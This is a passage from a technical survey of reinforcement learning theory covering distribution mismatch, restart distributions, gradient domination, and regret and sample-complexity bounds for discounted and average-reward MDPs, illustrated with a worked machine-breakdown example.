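To prove it, we add and subtract $V^\pi(s_t)$ at each step of the discounted sum of rewards under $\pi'$. Shifting the added terms by one step turns the sum into $V^\pi(s_0)$ plus the discounted sum of $r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$. The expected value of this last expression given $s_t$ and $a_t$ is the advantage $A^\pi(s_t,a_t)$.

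We can check the lemma on Case C with $\gamma = 0.99$. From a working machine, fast use is worth $1/0.0199 = 50.25$ and careful use is worth $0.8/0.01 = 80$. One careful step followed by fast use is worth $0.8 + 0.99 \times 50.25 = 50.55$, so the careful step's advantage over fast use is about 0.2975. A carefully used machine always keeps working, so $d(\text{working}) = 1$ and the lemma gives a difference of $100 \times 0.2975 = 29.75$, which equals $80 - 50.25$.

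The state weights in the lemma come from the new policy $\pi'$, but those in the gradient come from the current policy $\pi$, because $\pi$ generates the learner's data. Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch". The advantages of better actions can be tiny on average over the states the current policy visits but large in the states an optimal policy would visit. A learner that measures improvement on its own data then finds almost nothing to improve and stops far from the optimum.

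Their remedy is to train from a restart distribution $\mu$ that is more uniform than the distribution used to measure performance. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, calls a subroutine to find a policy with a large average advantage over the current one, then mixes a small fraction of it into the current policy. The steps are small because switching fully to an approximately better policy can lower the return. With rewards between 0 and $R$, every update improves the return from $\mu$, and the algorithm halts after at most $72R^2/\varepsilon^2$ calls to the subroutine. This bound does not depend on $\mu$, but the quality of the final policy does.

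### Why restarting everywhere bounds the mismatch

Let $\rho$ be the distribution of starting states on which performance counts, and $\pi^*$ an optimal policy. The mismatch coefficient is the largest ratio between the time $\pi^*$ spends in a state and the time the learner's data spend there:

$$\max_s \frac{d_\rho^{\pi^*}(s)}{d_\mu^{\pi}(s)}.$$

If $\mu$ gives every state some probability, the coefficient has a limit that holds for every policy the learner might be following. The term for $t = 0$ in the definition of $d_\mu^\pi(s)$ is $(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$. The other terms are not negative, so $d_\mu^\pi(s) \ge (1-\gamma)\mu(s)$. The numerator is a probability, so it is at most 1. Dividing gives

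$$\max_s \frac{d_\rho^{\pi^*}(s)}{d_\mu^{\pi}(s)} \le \max_s\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)} = \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\min_s \mu(s)}.$$

No step uses the transition probabilities. The bound holds both in an irreducible process and in one with many traps, because the learner's first state in each trajectory does not depend on its earlier actions.

The distribution $d_\mu^\pi$ satisfies $d = (1-\gamma)\mu + \gamma\, d P_\pi$, so it is the stationary distribution of a chain that follows $\pi$ with probability $\gamma$ at each step and otherwise restarts from a state drawn from $\mu$. This chain satisfies Doeblin's condition in one step, with minorization constant $\alpha = 1-\gamma$ and measure $\nu = \mu$, for every policy and environment. Discounting with restarts therefore provides the uniform ergodicity that average-reward theorems have to assume. In this chain, $1/((1-\gamma)\mu(s))$ is the average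 number of steps between restarts in state $s$.

The bound diverges as $\gamma$ approaches 1 and has no counterpart for the average reward. As Arda and Eryilmaz point out, the average reward depends on the stationary distribution, which does not depend on the starting distribution $\mu$, so no choice of $\mu$ can provide such a bound.

### Gradient domination

The return is not a concave function of the policy. In general, then, gradient ascent might stop at a policy where the gradient is zero but the return is poor. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, rule this out with a property called gradient domination, which means that the distance from the optimum is at most a constant times some measure of the size of the gradient. For policies whose parameters are the action probabilities, they prove

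$$V^{*}(\rho) - V^\pi(\rho) \le \max_s \frac{d_\rho^{\pi^*}(s)}{d_\mu^\pi(s)} \;\max_{\bar\pi}\,(\bar\pi - \pi)^\top \nabla_\pi V^\pi(\mu).$$

The last factor is the largest first-order gain from moving towards any other policy $\bar\pi$. The proof starts from the performance difference lemma for $\pi^*$ and $\pi$ and replaces the advantage in each state with the largest one available there, which is never negative. It then multiplies and divides each term by $d_\mu^\pi(s)$ and takes the largest ratio outside the sum. The remaining sum equals the largest first-order gain, because the best $\bar\pi$ picks the action with the largest advantage in every state.

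Thus a small gradient implies a nearly optimal policy only if the mismatch coefficient is not too large. Agarwal and colleagues show with a chain of $H+2$ states that this condition matters even when the learner computes gradients exactly. Each of the $H$ middle states has four actions, the only reward lies at the far end, and every trajectory starts at the near end. If the policy takes the one forward action with probability below ¼ in each state, the gradient's norm is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$. For $H = 1{,}000$ that is below $10^{-119}$, yet the policy's return is at least 125 below the optimum. Many higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use curvature to escape flat regions do not help either. Agarwal and colleagues note, however, that E3 and R-max solve the chain with polynomially many samples because they seek out unvisited states.

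Convergence rates usually contain the ratio to $\mu$ itself, $D = \max_s d_\rho^{\pi^*}(s)/\mu(s)$, which is at most $1/\min_s \mu(s)$. The mismatch coefficient is at most $D/(1-\gamma)$, though Agarwal and colleagues reserve the name "distribution mismatch coefficient" for $D$. The table gives the number of updates that suffice, with exact gradients, to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in a process with $N$ states and $k$ actions. The last column applies the bounds to case C with $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 1$, and $\rho$ and $\mu$ both uniform. There $D = 1$, because careful use never moves the machine from one state to the other.

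| Method | Updates that suffice | Case C |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient ascent | $64\gamma N k D^2 / ((1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2)$ | $2.5 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Softmax gradient with a log barrier | $320 N^2 k^2 D^2 / ((1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2)$ | $5.1 \times 10^{15}$ |
| Softmax natural gradient | $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ | 20,000 |
| Policy mirror descent with growing steps | $\frac{D}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$ | 530 |

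The first three bounds come from Agarwal and colleagues. The fourth comes from Xiao (2022). *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* also improves the first bound's dependence to $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/(1-\gamma)^5$. Mirror descent penalises each update for its distance from the current policy, and Xiao's version increases the step size by a factor of $1/\gamma$ at each iteration. These are all upper bounds, and the largest may reflect loose proofs more than slow methods.

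The bound for the natural gradient does not contain $D$. The natural gradient rescales the ordinary gradient by a matrix. Both depend on which states the policy visits, and the two dependences cancel. The resulting update is $\theta_{s,a} \leftarrow \theta_{s,a} + \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}A^\pi(s,a)$, with the same step size in every state. But this result assumes exact advantages in every state, including states the policy almost never visits.

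Coverage matters again when the learner has to estimate advantages from data. For policies built on features of states and actions, the bound of Agarwal and colleagues multiplies the sampling error by $\kappa$, which measures how well the starting distribution covers the feature directions that a good policy uses. The bound also multiplies the error from imperfect features by $D$. A sharper version replaces that product with the error measured on the states the good policy visits. For any set of features, some starting distribution makes $\kappa$ polynomial in the number of features, regardless of the number of states. This weakens the coverage requirement, but the learner still has to be able to start from that distribution. Xiao's sample bound assumes a generative model and contains $D^3/(1-\gamma)^8$.

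### The breakable machine with and without restarts

In case C with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\mu$ uniform over the two states, the bound on the mismatch coefficient is $1/(0.01 \times 0.5) = 200$. The actual coefficient, for performance from a working machine, is 2 if the current policy always uses the machine carefully and 3.98 if it always uses it fast. Under fast use, the steepest first-order gain is $100 \times 0.2513 \times 0.2975 = 7.47$, where 0.2513 is the discounted share of time that the machine works. Multiplying by 3.98 gives 29.75, the exact distance from the optimum, so gradient domination holds with equality. The coefficient would reach 200 only if the machine were certain to break on its first fast step.

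Gradient ascent succeeds because of the restarts. They replace the learner's machine with a working one every 200 steps on average, fifty times as often as the repairable machine in case A starts working again. Breakdown is still permanent in the problem's definition, but each new trajectory starts with a working machine. The learner sees many breakdowns under fast use and few losses under careful use. The return falls steadily as fast use becomes more likely, so ascent moves towards careful use from any starting policy.

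If $\mu$ puts all its weight on the broken state, every trajectory starts broken and stays broken, so the return and its gradient are 0 under every policy. The working state has $d_\mu^\pi = 0$, so the mismatch coefficient for performance from a working machine is infinite. Conservative policy iteration stops immediately and returns its initial policy, which may always use the machine fast. The natural gradient doesn't help, since Agarwal and colleagues first remove every state the learner cannot reach from its starting distribution.

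A small mismatch coefficient $D$ does not make the bound useful if the starting distribution is the wrong one. Xiao observes that $D = 1$ when $\rho$ and $\mu$ are both the stationary distribution of an optimal policy, though that distribution may leave out some states. In case C, the stationary distribution under careful use puts all its mass on the broken state. If $\rho$ and $\mu$ both equal this distribution, then $D = 1$ and the bound guarantees a nearly optimal policy after 530 updates, but only because every policy is optimal when the machine starts out broken.

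The starting distribution doesn't have to cover every state either. If every trajectory starts with a working machine, then $\min_s \mu(s) = 0$ and the general bound is infinite, but $D = 1$ and the mismatch coefficient is at most 100. The learner doesn't need to start in the broken state because an optimal policy never visits it, but it does need a new working machine for each trajectory.

### Full coverage does not guarantee speed

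Practical policy-gradient methods mostly use softmax policies, in which $\pi(a \mid s)$ is proportional to $\exp(\theta_{s,a})$. The gradient is then

$$\frac{\partial V^{\pi}(\mu)}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, d_\mu^{\pi}(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\, A^{\pi}(s,a).$$

A restart distribution keeps the factor $d_\mu^\pi(s)$ away from 0, but it does not do the same for $\pi(a \mid s)$. When a policy gives an action a probability close to 0, the gradient for that action is also close to 0, even if the action is the best one.

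Agarwal and colleagues prove that softmax gradient ascent still converges to an optimal policy if $\mu$ is positive in every state and the steps are small enough. They give no rate and conjecture that convergence can be exponentially slow. They also leave open whether it converges without full coverage, since $d_\mu^\pi(s)$ works like a learning rate for state $s$ and may shrink as the policy changes. They get a polynomial rate by adding the log barrier in the table, a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability goes to 0.

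Mei and colleagues proved in 2020 that the unpenalised method needs a number of updates proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, drew attention to the constant in front, which contains the inverse square of the lowest probability that the algorithm ever gives to an optimal action. In case C this is harmless. Careful use starts at probability ½ and only becomes more likely, so the factor is 4. But nothing in the theorem prevents the probability from becoming astronomically small in other problems, and Li and colleagues construct one in which softmax gradient ascent takes at least

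$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,N^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates, where $\eta$ is the step size and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. After any smaller number of updates, the return averaged over starting states is still more than 0.07 below the optimum. Here $\mu$ is uniform, the initial policy is uniform, the gradients are exact and no state has more than three actions. The ratio $D$ is at most $N$, so poor coverage cannot be the cause.

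The construction is a chain of key states, about as many as the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, each with many auxiliary states attached. The first two key states take at least about $N/\eta$ updates to learn. Each later one takes at least about $t^{1.5}$ updates, where $t$ is the number needed by the key state two places before it. Ignoring constants, if the first takes a million updates, the twenty-first takes around $10^{346}$. Li and colleagues link this to delayed rewards, which make it hard to tell which action to credit while other states are still changing.

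The result requires a discount factor above 0.96 and at least a constant times $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$ states, so it is a worst case for large problems. It also applies only to the plain policy gradient. The natural gradient's update contains neither $d_\mu^\pi(s)$ nor $\pi(a \mid s)$, and its iteration bound of $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ holds for this chain too. A restart distribution with full support rules out low state-visitation probabilities as a cause of a small gradient at a bad policy, but other parts of the algorithm have to deal with low action probabilities.

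### When a fresh start is available

The restart assumption clearly holds for many tasks. A program that learns a board game or controls a simulated robot can be restarted as often as needed, and its designers can often choose the starting states. Kakade and Langford suggest choosing them using prior knowledge of which states an optimal policy tends to visit. In such a setting, requiring the environment to mix would be unnecessary, since a simulation that goes wrong can be restarted.

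Episodic tasks provide less. Restarting lets the learner recover from accidents, but episodes usually start from one or a few states, which may not cover the states it needs. The chain of Agarwal and colleagues restarts after every trajectory, but always at the near end, so $D$ is infinite. The machine in case C is easier because episodes that start with it in working order cover the only state that matters.

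The theorems compare the final policy's return with the optimum, so they leave out the cost of restarting physical equipment and any damage done during learning. Suppose conservative policy iteration starts from fast use in case C with $\mu$ uniform. On Kakade and Langford's scale, where returns lie between 0 and 1, the average advantage of switching to careful use is only about 0.00075. To be sure of detecting it, the algorithm must set $\varepsilon$ no higher than that, and the first evaluation alone then needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$, or 1.8 million, restarts, before constants and logarithms. The algorithm does find careful use, but half of these restarts begin with a working machine, and nearly all of those roughly 900,000 machines break because the trajectories have to run for around 900 steps.

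Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets*, call the opposite setting the most realistic one. Their agent starts in an unknown environment, which it may observe only partially, and follows a single chain of experience without resets or simulation. They obtain nearly optimal average reward, but only in "connected" environments, where the agent can recover by itself. Case C is not such an environment.

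### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work concerns a different mismatch with a similar name. Many practical algorithms for discounted problems don't give later states the smaller weights that the formula for $d_\mu^\pi$ requires. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (2025) bounds the resulting error. Under an additional smoothness assumption, the biased algorithm keeps returning to policies at which the exact gradient, suitably normalised, has a squared norm of order $(1-\gamma)^2$ or less. This bound is small when the horizon is long, but by gradient domination, a small gradient implies a good policy only if the learner's data cover the states that an optimal policy visits.

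Some work that drops the discount factor also assumes full support. Lee and Ryu's 2026 policy-gradient theorem covers multichain processes, but they still require an initial distribution that gives every state positive probability. In case C, some of the learner's runs therefore begin with a working machine.

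## 2004 to 2023: from one policy's mixing time to every policy's

E3 plans on a learned model, so its guarantee involves only the mixing time of the policy it competes with. Many later average-reward algorithms are model-free, storing action values or a policy instead of a model. They improve the policy gradually during one uninterrupted run, so each new policy starts in whatever state the previous one reached. The proofs for most of these algorithms therefore assume that every policy mixes. This assumption came from research on a different problem, in which rewards change over time.

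### An expert in every state

*Experts in a Markov Decision Process* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2004) studies a process whose reward function may change at every step while its transition probabilities stay fixed. The journal version, *Online Markov Decision Processes* (2009), lets an adversary choose the changes. The learner knows the transition probabilities and competes with the best single policy in hindsight. Its regret depends only on a "horizon time" of the process and the logarithm of the number of actions, not on the number of states.

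The method runs a separate learning algorithm in every state, which gradually shifts probability towards the actions that have done well there. The score of an action is its value under the current policy $\pi$, which includes its later consequences:

$$q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) - g(\pi) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,h^\pi(s').$$

An average-reward version of the performance difference lemma explains why local learning is enough. For any two policies $\pi'$ and $\pi$ that each have one recurrent class,

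$$g(\pi') - g(\pi) = \sum_s \mu_{\pi'}(s) \sum_a \big(\pi'(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big)\, q^\pi(s,a).$$

In case A, the repairable machine, the fast policy's action value is 0.780 higher for careful use than for fast use. The careful policy spends half its time in the working state, so the lemma gives a difference in gain of 0.390, which equals 0.4 minus 0.0099. If the algorithm in each state has low regret, the weighted sum over states is also low.

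The lemma compares gains, but a learner that keeps changing its policy never quite reaches the stationary distribution of any of them. Even-Dar and colleagues control this gap by assuming a common contraction rate, a number $c < 1$ such that

$$\|(d-d')P_\pi\|_1 \le c\,\|d-d'\|_1 \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and all distributions } d, d'.$$

Papers usually write $c = e^{-1/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is roughly $1/(1-c)$. Suppose that from one step to the next no row of the transition matrix changes by more than $\delta$ in total absolute value. Writing $\mu - \mu' = (\mu-\mu')P + \mu'(P-P')$ for the two stationary distributions shows that they differ by at most $\delta/(1-c)$. At each step the learner's distance from the current stationary distribution shrinks by the factor $c$ and then grows by at most that amount. It therefore settles at no more than

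$$\frac{\delta}{(1-c)^2} \approx \kappa^2\delta.$$

In case A, $\kappa$ is about 5,000, so the bound keeps the distance below 0.1 only if $\delta$ is at most $4 \times 10^{-9}$. In case C, where breakdown is avoidable but permanent, careful use has $c = 1$ and the bound is infinite. If an earlier policy broke the machine, it stays broken no matter how slowly the policy changes afterwards.

### One step is a strict test

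Requiring a common contraction rate amounts to requiring every policy to satisfy Markov's overlap condition with the same margin. This is stricter than a common bound on the mixing time, and the queue with room for ten customers can fail it. If the queue's length changes by at most one per step, lengths 0 and 10 have no next length in common, so $c = 1$, although the queue may still mix quickly enough to meet the mixing-time bound.

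*Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (Lazić, Yin and colleagues, 2021) defines the rate on state-action pairs instead of states. The chain first draws the next state from $p(\cdot \mid s,a)$ and then the next action from $\pi$. The second draw follows the same rule for every pair, so it does not change the distance between their distributions, and the rate is the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of any two pairs. The rate therefore does not depend on the policy, and "for every policy" becomes a condition on the transition probabilities alone. The condition fails if two actions lead with certainty to different states, so it excludes every deterministic process in which the agent can affect the next state. In case C it fails even for a policy that always uses the machine fast, because the maximum includes the unused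 careful action.

MDP-OOMD, an algorithm from *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes*, has weaker requirements. It requires every policy's chain to be irreducible and aperiodic and takes the largest mixing time as its parameter, so it can cover the queue. Its definition of $t_{\text{mix}}$ is slightly stricter than the usual one, with a total variation distance of 1/8 instead of 1/4, which raises the mixing time in case A from 3,466 to 6,931 steps.

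### Estimating action values from one run

The learner no longer knows the transition probabilities, so it has to estimate action values from its own experience. MDP-OOMD divides the $T$ steps into episodes of equal length and keeps the policy fixed within each. For a visit to state $s$, it adds up the rewards over a window of about

$$W = 4\,t_{\text{mix}} \log_2 T$$

steps. By the end of the window, the state distribution is within $T^{-4}$ of the stationary one, so later rewards equal the gain almost exactly, whatever the learner did in $s$. The expected sum therefore differs from $q^\pi(s,a)$ by a constant, $W$ times the gain, which is the same for all actions and does not affect their ranking. To credit the right action, the algorithm divides the sum by the probability with which the policy chose it. It leaves a gap of $W$ steps between windows to make them nearly independent, and averages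 them. In case A with $T = 10^{12}$, one window is about 1.1 million steps long, during which a carefully used machine breaks around 55 times.

The mixing time also limits how large the values can be. With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected rewards of two chains at the same step differ by at most the total variation distance between their state distributions. That distance is at most 1 during the first $t_{\text{mix}}$ steps, at most 1/2 during the next $t_{\text{mix}}$, then 1/4, and so on, so the span of the bias is at most $2\,t_{\text{mix}}$. The paper compares the mixing time to $1/(1-\gamma)$ in discounted problems, where the discount factor limits both trajectory length and the size of the values.

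After each episode, MDP-OOMD changes its action probabilities in every state by a small relative amount. It uses optimistic online mirror descent, which treats the last estimates as predictions of the next ones, with a logarithmic penalty that prevents abrupt changes in any probability. Within an episode, the expected total shortfall of the rewards below the gain equals the bias at the final state minus the bias at the initial state. Each episode starts in the state where the previous one ended, so over the whole run these terms nearly cancel, leaving at each switch only the difference between the two successive policies' biases at that state. If the policy changed abruptly, each switch could add a shortfall of order $t_{\text{mix}}$.

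### Why the bounds also count visits

A window gives information about a state only if the policy visits that state. Even-Dar and colleagues did not face this problem, because their learner could calculate every action value from the known transition probabilities. MDP-OOMD needs two further quantities:

$$t_{\text{hit}} = \max_\pi \max_s \frac{1}{\mu_\pi(s)}, \qquad \rho = \max_\pi \sum_s \frac{\mu_{*}(s)}{\mu_\pi(s)},$$

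where $\mu_*$ is the stationary distribution of an optimal policy. The hitting time $t_{\text{hit}}$ sets the length of an episode, about $t_{\text{mix}}\,t_{\text{hit}}$ steps up to logarithms, which is long enough for every state to appear.

The mismatch term $\rho$ comes from the performance difference lemma, which weights errors in state $s$ by $\mu_*(s)$. The variance of the estimates for that state is proportional to $1/\mu_\pi(s)$, because a rarely visited state yields few windows. Multiplying these two factors and summing over states gives $\rho$, which is at least the number of states and at most $t_{\text{hit}}$. In case A, the fast policy spends just under 1% of its time in the working state, so $t_{\text{hit}} = 101$ and $\rho = 51$.

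Irreducibility keeps this ratio finite, as a restart distribution does in discounted problems. In Case B, breakdown is certain and permanent, so the long-run fraction of time in the working state is zero under every policy. Case B still satisfies the common contraction rate, with $\kappa$ near 10,000, but its hitting time is infinite, so the MDP-OOMD theorem does not apply.

### From $T^{3/4}$ to $\sqrt{T}$

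*POLITEX* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to large state spaces, where the learner approximates action values by a weighted sum of features. It chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the sum of that action's past value estimates. The analysis assumes a single recurrent class and a common contraction rate. It also assumes that every policy "excites" the features, meaning that the policy's own data determine all the weights.

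Read literally, this last condition requires every policy to take every action when there is one feature for each state-action pair, and a deterministic policy never does. At best, the condition can hold for the randomised policies that the algorithm produces.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Lazić and colleagues (*Exploration-Enhanced Politex*, 2019) call this assumption "often unrealistic" and require it of only one exploration policy, which the user must supply. The learner follows this policy for about $\log T$ steps, takes one random action, follows the policy under evaluation for about $T^{1/5}$ steps, and repeats. The exploration segments act as "soft resets" within a single run. They weaken the regret guarantee from $T^{3/4}$ to $T^{4/5}$, and they still depend on uniform mixing, because an exploration policy can return the learner only to states that the policy can reach. In case C, no policy can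 return the learner to the other states once the machine breaks.

Lazić and colleagues later reduced the regret of Politex to order $\sqrt{T}$ under nearly the same assumptions. Their analysis requires an accurate estimate only of the average of all past action values, where errors from separate phases partly cancel. They also use the slow change of the policies to tighten the bound on the difference between actual rewards and gains. The constant contains $1/(1-c)^2$.

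Their experiments do not test the mixing assumption, because both simulators reset after at most 1,000 steps. In one, a cart balances a pole, and in the other, a moving cup catches a ball. The first also resets when the pole falls, so a fall has no lasting consequences. A version of Politex that trains one network on stored data matched the original after the same number of phases and ran faster.

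The table lists the guarantees for $N$ states and $k$ actions, omitting constants and logarithms. *Sharper Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang and Xie, 2023) lists the bounds for AAPI (adaptive approximate policy iteration) and MDP-EXP2, which both use features and assume uniform mixing. Here $\varepsilon_0$ is the error that remains because the features cannot represent the values exactly, and $\text{sp}$ is the span of the optimal bias. The last column gives the number of steps after which each bound on the average regret per step falls to 0.1 in case A.

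| Algorithm | Assumption | Regret after $T$ steps | Case A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politex | one recurrent class, common contraction rate and feature excitation for every policy | $T^{3/4} + \varepsilon_0 T$; without features $t_{\text{mix}}^3 t_{\text{hit}}\sqrt{Nk}\,T^{3/4}$ | $10^{59}$ |
| Politex, 2021 analysis | nearly the same | $\sqrt{T}$ | – |
| Exploration-enhanced Politex | as Politex, but feature excitation for one known policy | $T^{4/5} + \varepsilon_0 T$ | – |
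| AAPI | uniform mixing | $t_{\text{mix}}^2(\rho N k)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$ | $10^{28}$ |
| MDP-EXP2 | uniform mixing | $Nk\sqrt{t_{\text{mix}}^3 T}$ | $10^{15}$ |
| MDP-OOMD | every policy irreducible and aperiodic | $\sqrt{t_{\text{mix}}^3\,\rho\,k\,T}$ | $10^{15}$ |
| Optimistic Q-learning | weakly communicating | $\text{sp}\,(Nk)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$ | $10^{14}$ |
| UCB-AVG | weakly communicating | $N^5k^2\,\text{sp}\sqrt{T}$ | $10^{13}$ |

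The bounds for MDP-OOMD and MDP-EXP2 are on expected regret, while the 2021 bound for Politex holds with high probability. The figures in the last column show how much a cubed mixing time weakens a guarantee, even in a process with two states, but they do not predict how long an algorithm actually takes.

### Optimistic Q-learning without uniform mixing

Optimistic Q-learning requires a weakly communicating process and an upper bound on the span of the optimal bias, but no assumption that any policy mixes. It replaces the average-reward problem with a discounted one, with a horizon $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ set by the algorithm, and adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried.

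The exponent 2/3 comes from approximating the average-reward problem with a discounted one. The optimal discounted value times $1-\gamma$ differs from the best gain by at most $\text{sp}/H$ in every state, which adds up to a loss of order $T/H$ over the run. Learning the discounted values adds a loss of order $\sqrt{HT}$. A longer horizon reduces the first loss and increases the second, and they balance at $H = T^{1/3}$, where both are of order $T^{2/3}$.

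Although optimistic Q-learning has the slower rate, its bound in case A, where the span is 4,000, stays below the bound for MDP-OOMD until about $6 \times 10^{17}$ steps. The optimistic Q-learning bound is linear in the span, while the MDP-OOMD bound grows with the mixing time to the power 3/2 and also depends on $\rho$.

UCB-AVG, the algorithm of Zhang and Xie, achieves regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ under the weaker assumption. Its horizon has to be at least of order $\sqrt{T}$ to keep the discounting error small enough, and at that length the earlier analysis would give a useless regret bound. UCB-AVG therefore keeps a fixed reference estimate of the values, averages it over many samples, and learns only the small remaining difference from recent data. It also estimates differences in value between pairs of states, which sharpens the bound on the noise. The regret bound has a factor of $N^5k^2$,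 which is harmless with two states but reaches $4 \times 10^{10}$ with 100 states and two actions.

The weakly communicating condition still excludes case C. Both papers credit Bartlett and Tewari (2009) with showing that low regret requires it.

### How much regret does slow mixing force?

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer proved in 2010 that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{DNkT}$, where the diameter $D$ is the largest expected time to get from one state to another under the quickest policy. In case A, $D$ is 10,000, the expected time for a broken machine to start working again. The formula gives an average regret of 0.1 after about four million steps, compared with $10^{13}$ steps or more in the table.

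Ortner showed that regret can scale with the square root of the mixing time, with a bound of $\sqrt{t_{\text{mix}}NkT}$ up to logarithmic factors. His algorithm treats each deterministic policy as a bandit arm with an unknown average reward. It estimates that reward from a sample path pieced together from stored observations, adds a margin that grows with $\sqrt{t_{\text{mix}}}$, and follows the policy with the highest total. Because different policies can use the same observations, the regret bound depends on the number of state-action pairs, not the number of policies.

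The 2010 lower bound implies that the result is the best possible in these four quantities, but the algorithm is impractical. It evaluates all $k^N$ deterministic policies and needs an upper bound on the mixing time in advance. The theorem also requires a minimum number of steps, about $6 \times 10^{24}$ in case A. Ortner suggests replacing an unknown mixing time with $\log T$, which adds a constant that is exponential in $t_{\text{mix}}$.

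### Samples from a simulator

A learner with a generative model can sample from any state without having to reach it, so the states it samples no longer depend on its policy. But the bounds on how many samples it needs to find a policy whose gain is within $\varepsilon$ of the best still depend on the mixing time.

Mengdi Wang's primal-dual method (2017) writes the problem as a game between a vector of state values and a vector giving the share of time spent in each state-action pair, and updates both after each sample. Its bound contains a factor $\tau^2$, where $\tau$ measures how far stationary distributions can be from uniform. In case A, $\tau$ is about 2,550. Jin and Sidford removed this factor in 2020 with a similar method. Their *Towards Tight Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Average-reward MDPs* (2021) gives a lower bound and an upper bound with a single factor of $t_{\text{mix}}$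 but a worse dependence on $\varepsilon$.

| Result | Samples | Case A, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Wang (2017) | $\tau^2\,t_{\text{mix}}^2\,Nk/\varepsilon^2$ | $3 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Jin and Sidford (2020) | $t_{\text{mix}}^2\,Nk/\varepsilon^2$ | $5 \times 10^{9}$ |
| Jin and Sidford (2021) | $t_{\text{mix}}\,Nk/\varepsilon^3$ | $1.4 \times 10^{7}$ |
| Lower bound (2021) | $t_{\text{mix}}\,Nk/\varepsilon^2$ | $1.4 \times 10^{6}$ |

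A variant of the machine shows why no method can avoid the factor $t_{\text{mix}}$. It earns 1 a step while working and 0 while broken, and a broken machine starts working again with probability $1/L$ at each step. The operator chooses among $k$ settings. Under an ordinary setting, a working machine breaks with probability $1/L$ at each step, so the gain is ½. One setting may be slightly gentler, with a breakdown probability of $(1-\delta)/L$, which raises the gain to $1/(2-\delta)$, or about $½ + \delta/4$. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best gain, the learner must be able to find a gentler setting with $\delta$ of about $4\varepsilon$.

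Suppose $L = 10{,}000$ and the gentler setting has a gain of 0.51. In a million samples, an ordinary setting breaks the machine about 100 times and the gentler one about 96 times, while chance moves these counts by about 10. The difference reaches twice the chance variation only after about 26 million samples of each setting. In general, the learner needs on the order of $L/\delta^2$ samples per setting. The mixing time is about $0.35L$, so the number of samples needed grows as $t_{\text{mix}}/\varepsilon^2$.

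With many machines, the number of samples needed also depends on the number of states. Suppose an operator looks after $N/2$ machines, one at a time, and at each step moves to a randomly chosen one with probability $1/L$. The new machine is working if the last one was, and broken otherwise. The mixing time is still of order $L$. Samples from one machine give no information about the settings of another, and the learner has to be right about most of them, so the total number of samples is of order $t_{\text{mix}}Nk/\varepsilon^2$.

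The same machine suggests why the 2020 upper bound was too large by a factor of $t_{\text{mix}}$. A working machine has a value $L/2$ higher than a broken one. An analysis that uses only the size of this gap has to allow for a variance of order $L^2$ in each sampled value. But breakdowns happen only with probability $1/L$, so the actual variance is about $L/4$.

The 2021 upper bound comes from solving a discounted problem with a horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ of order $t_{\text{mix}}/\varepsilon$. Solving a discounted problem to within an error $\varepsilon'$ generally takes about $Nk/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon'^2)$ samples. An error of $\varepsilon$ in the gain corresponds to $\varepsilon' = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so the number of samples is about $Nk/((1-\gamma)\varepsilon^2)$, or $t_{\text{mix}}Nk/\varepsilon^3$.

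Wang and colleagues found that the general discounted rate overstates the number of samples needed when every policy mixes. The number is then about $t_{\text{mix}}Nk/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon'^2)$, and they prove that its dependence on the mixing time, the horizon and the error is optimal. If they assume only that one optimal policy mixes, their bound has a second factor of $t_{\text{mix}}$.

Substituting $\varepsilon' = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ into the rate for uniform mixing cancels the dependence on the horizon and leaves $t_{\text{mix}}Nk/\varepsilon^2$, which matches Jin and Sidford's lower bound. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn proved the matching average-reward upper bound, up to logarithms, in a second paper later in 2023.

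### The bounds in 2026

By the end of 2023, regret bounds of order $\sqrt{T}$ had replaced the $T^{3/4}$ bound of Politex and the $T^{2/3}$ bound of optimistic Q-learning. The simulator bound is now optimal for a given mixing time, so improving on it requires replacing the mixing time with another quantity.

Bounds in terms of the bias span do this. Zhang and Xie note that $t_{\text{mix}}$ can be arbitrarily large while the span stays small. The machine with the optional one-step repair has policies that never mix, but the span of its optimal bias is only 0.8.

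*Reusing Samples in Variance Reduction* (Jin, Karmarkar and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of samples in another way, by using the same random samples in every stage of the calculation. The method covers average-reward processes by reducing them to discounted ones. It also multiplies vectors by the full transition matrix, so it speeds up planning in a known environment but does not help a learner that has only its own experience.

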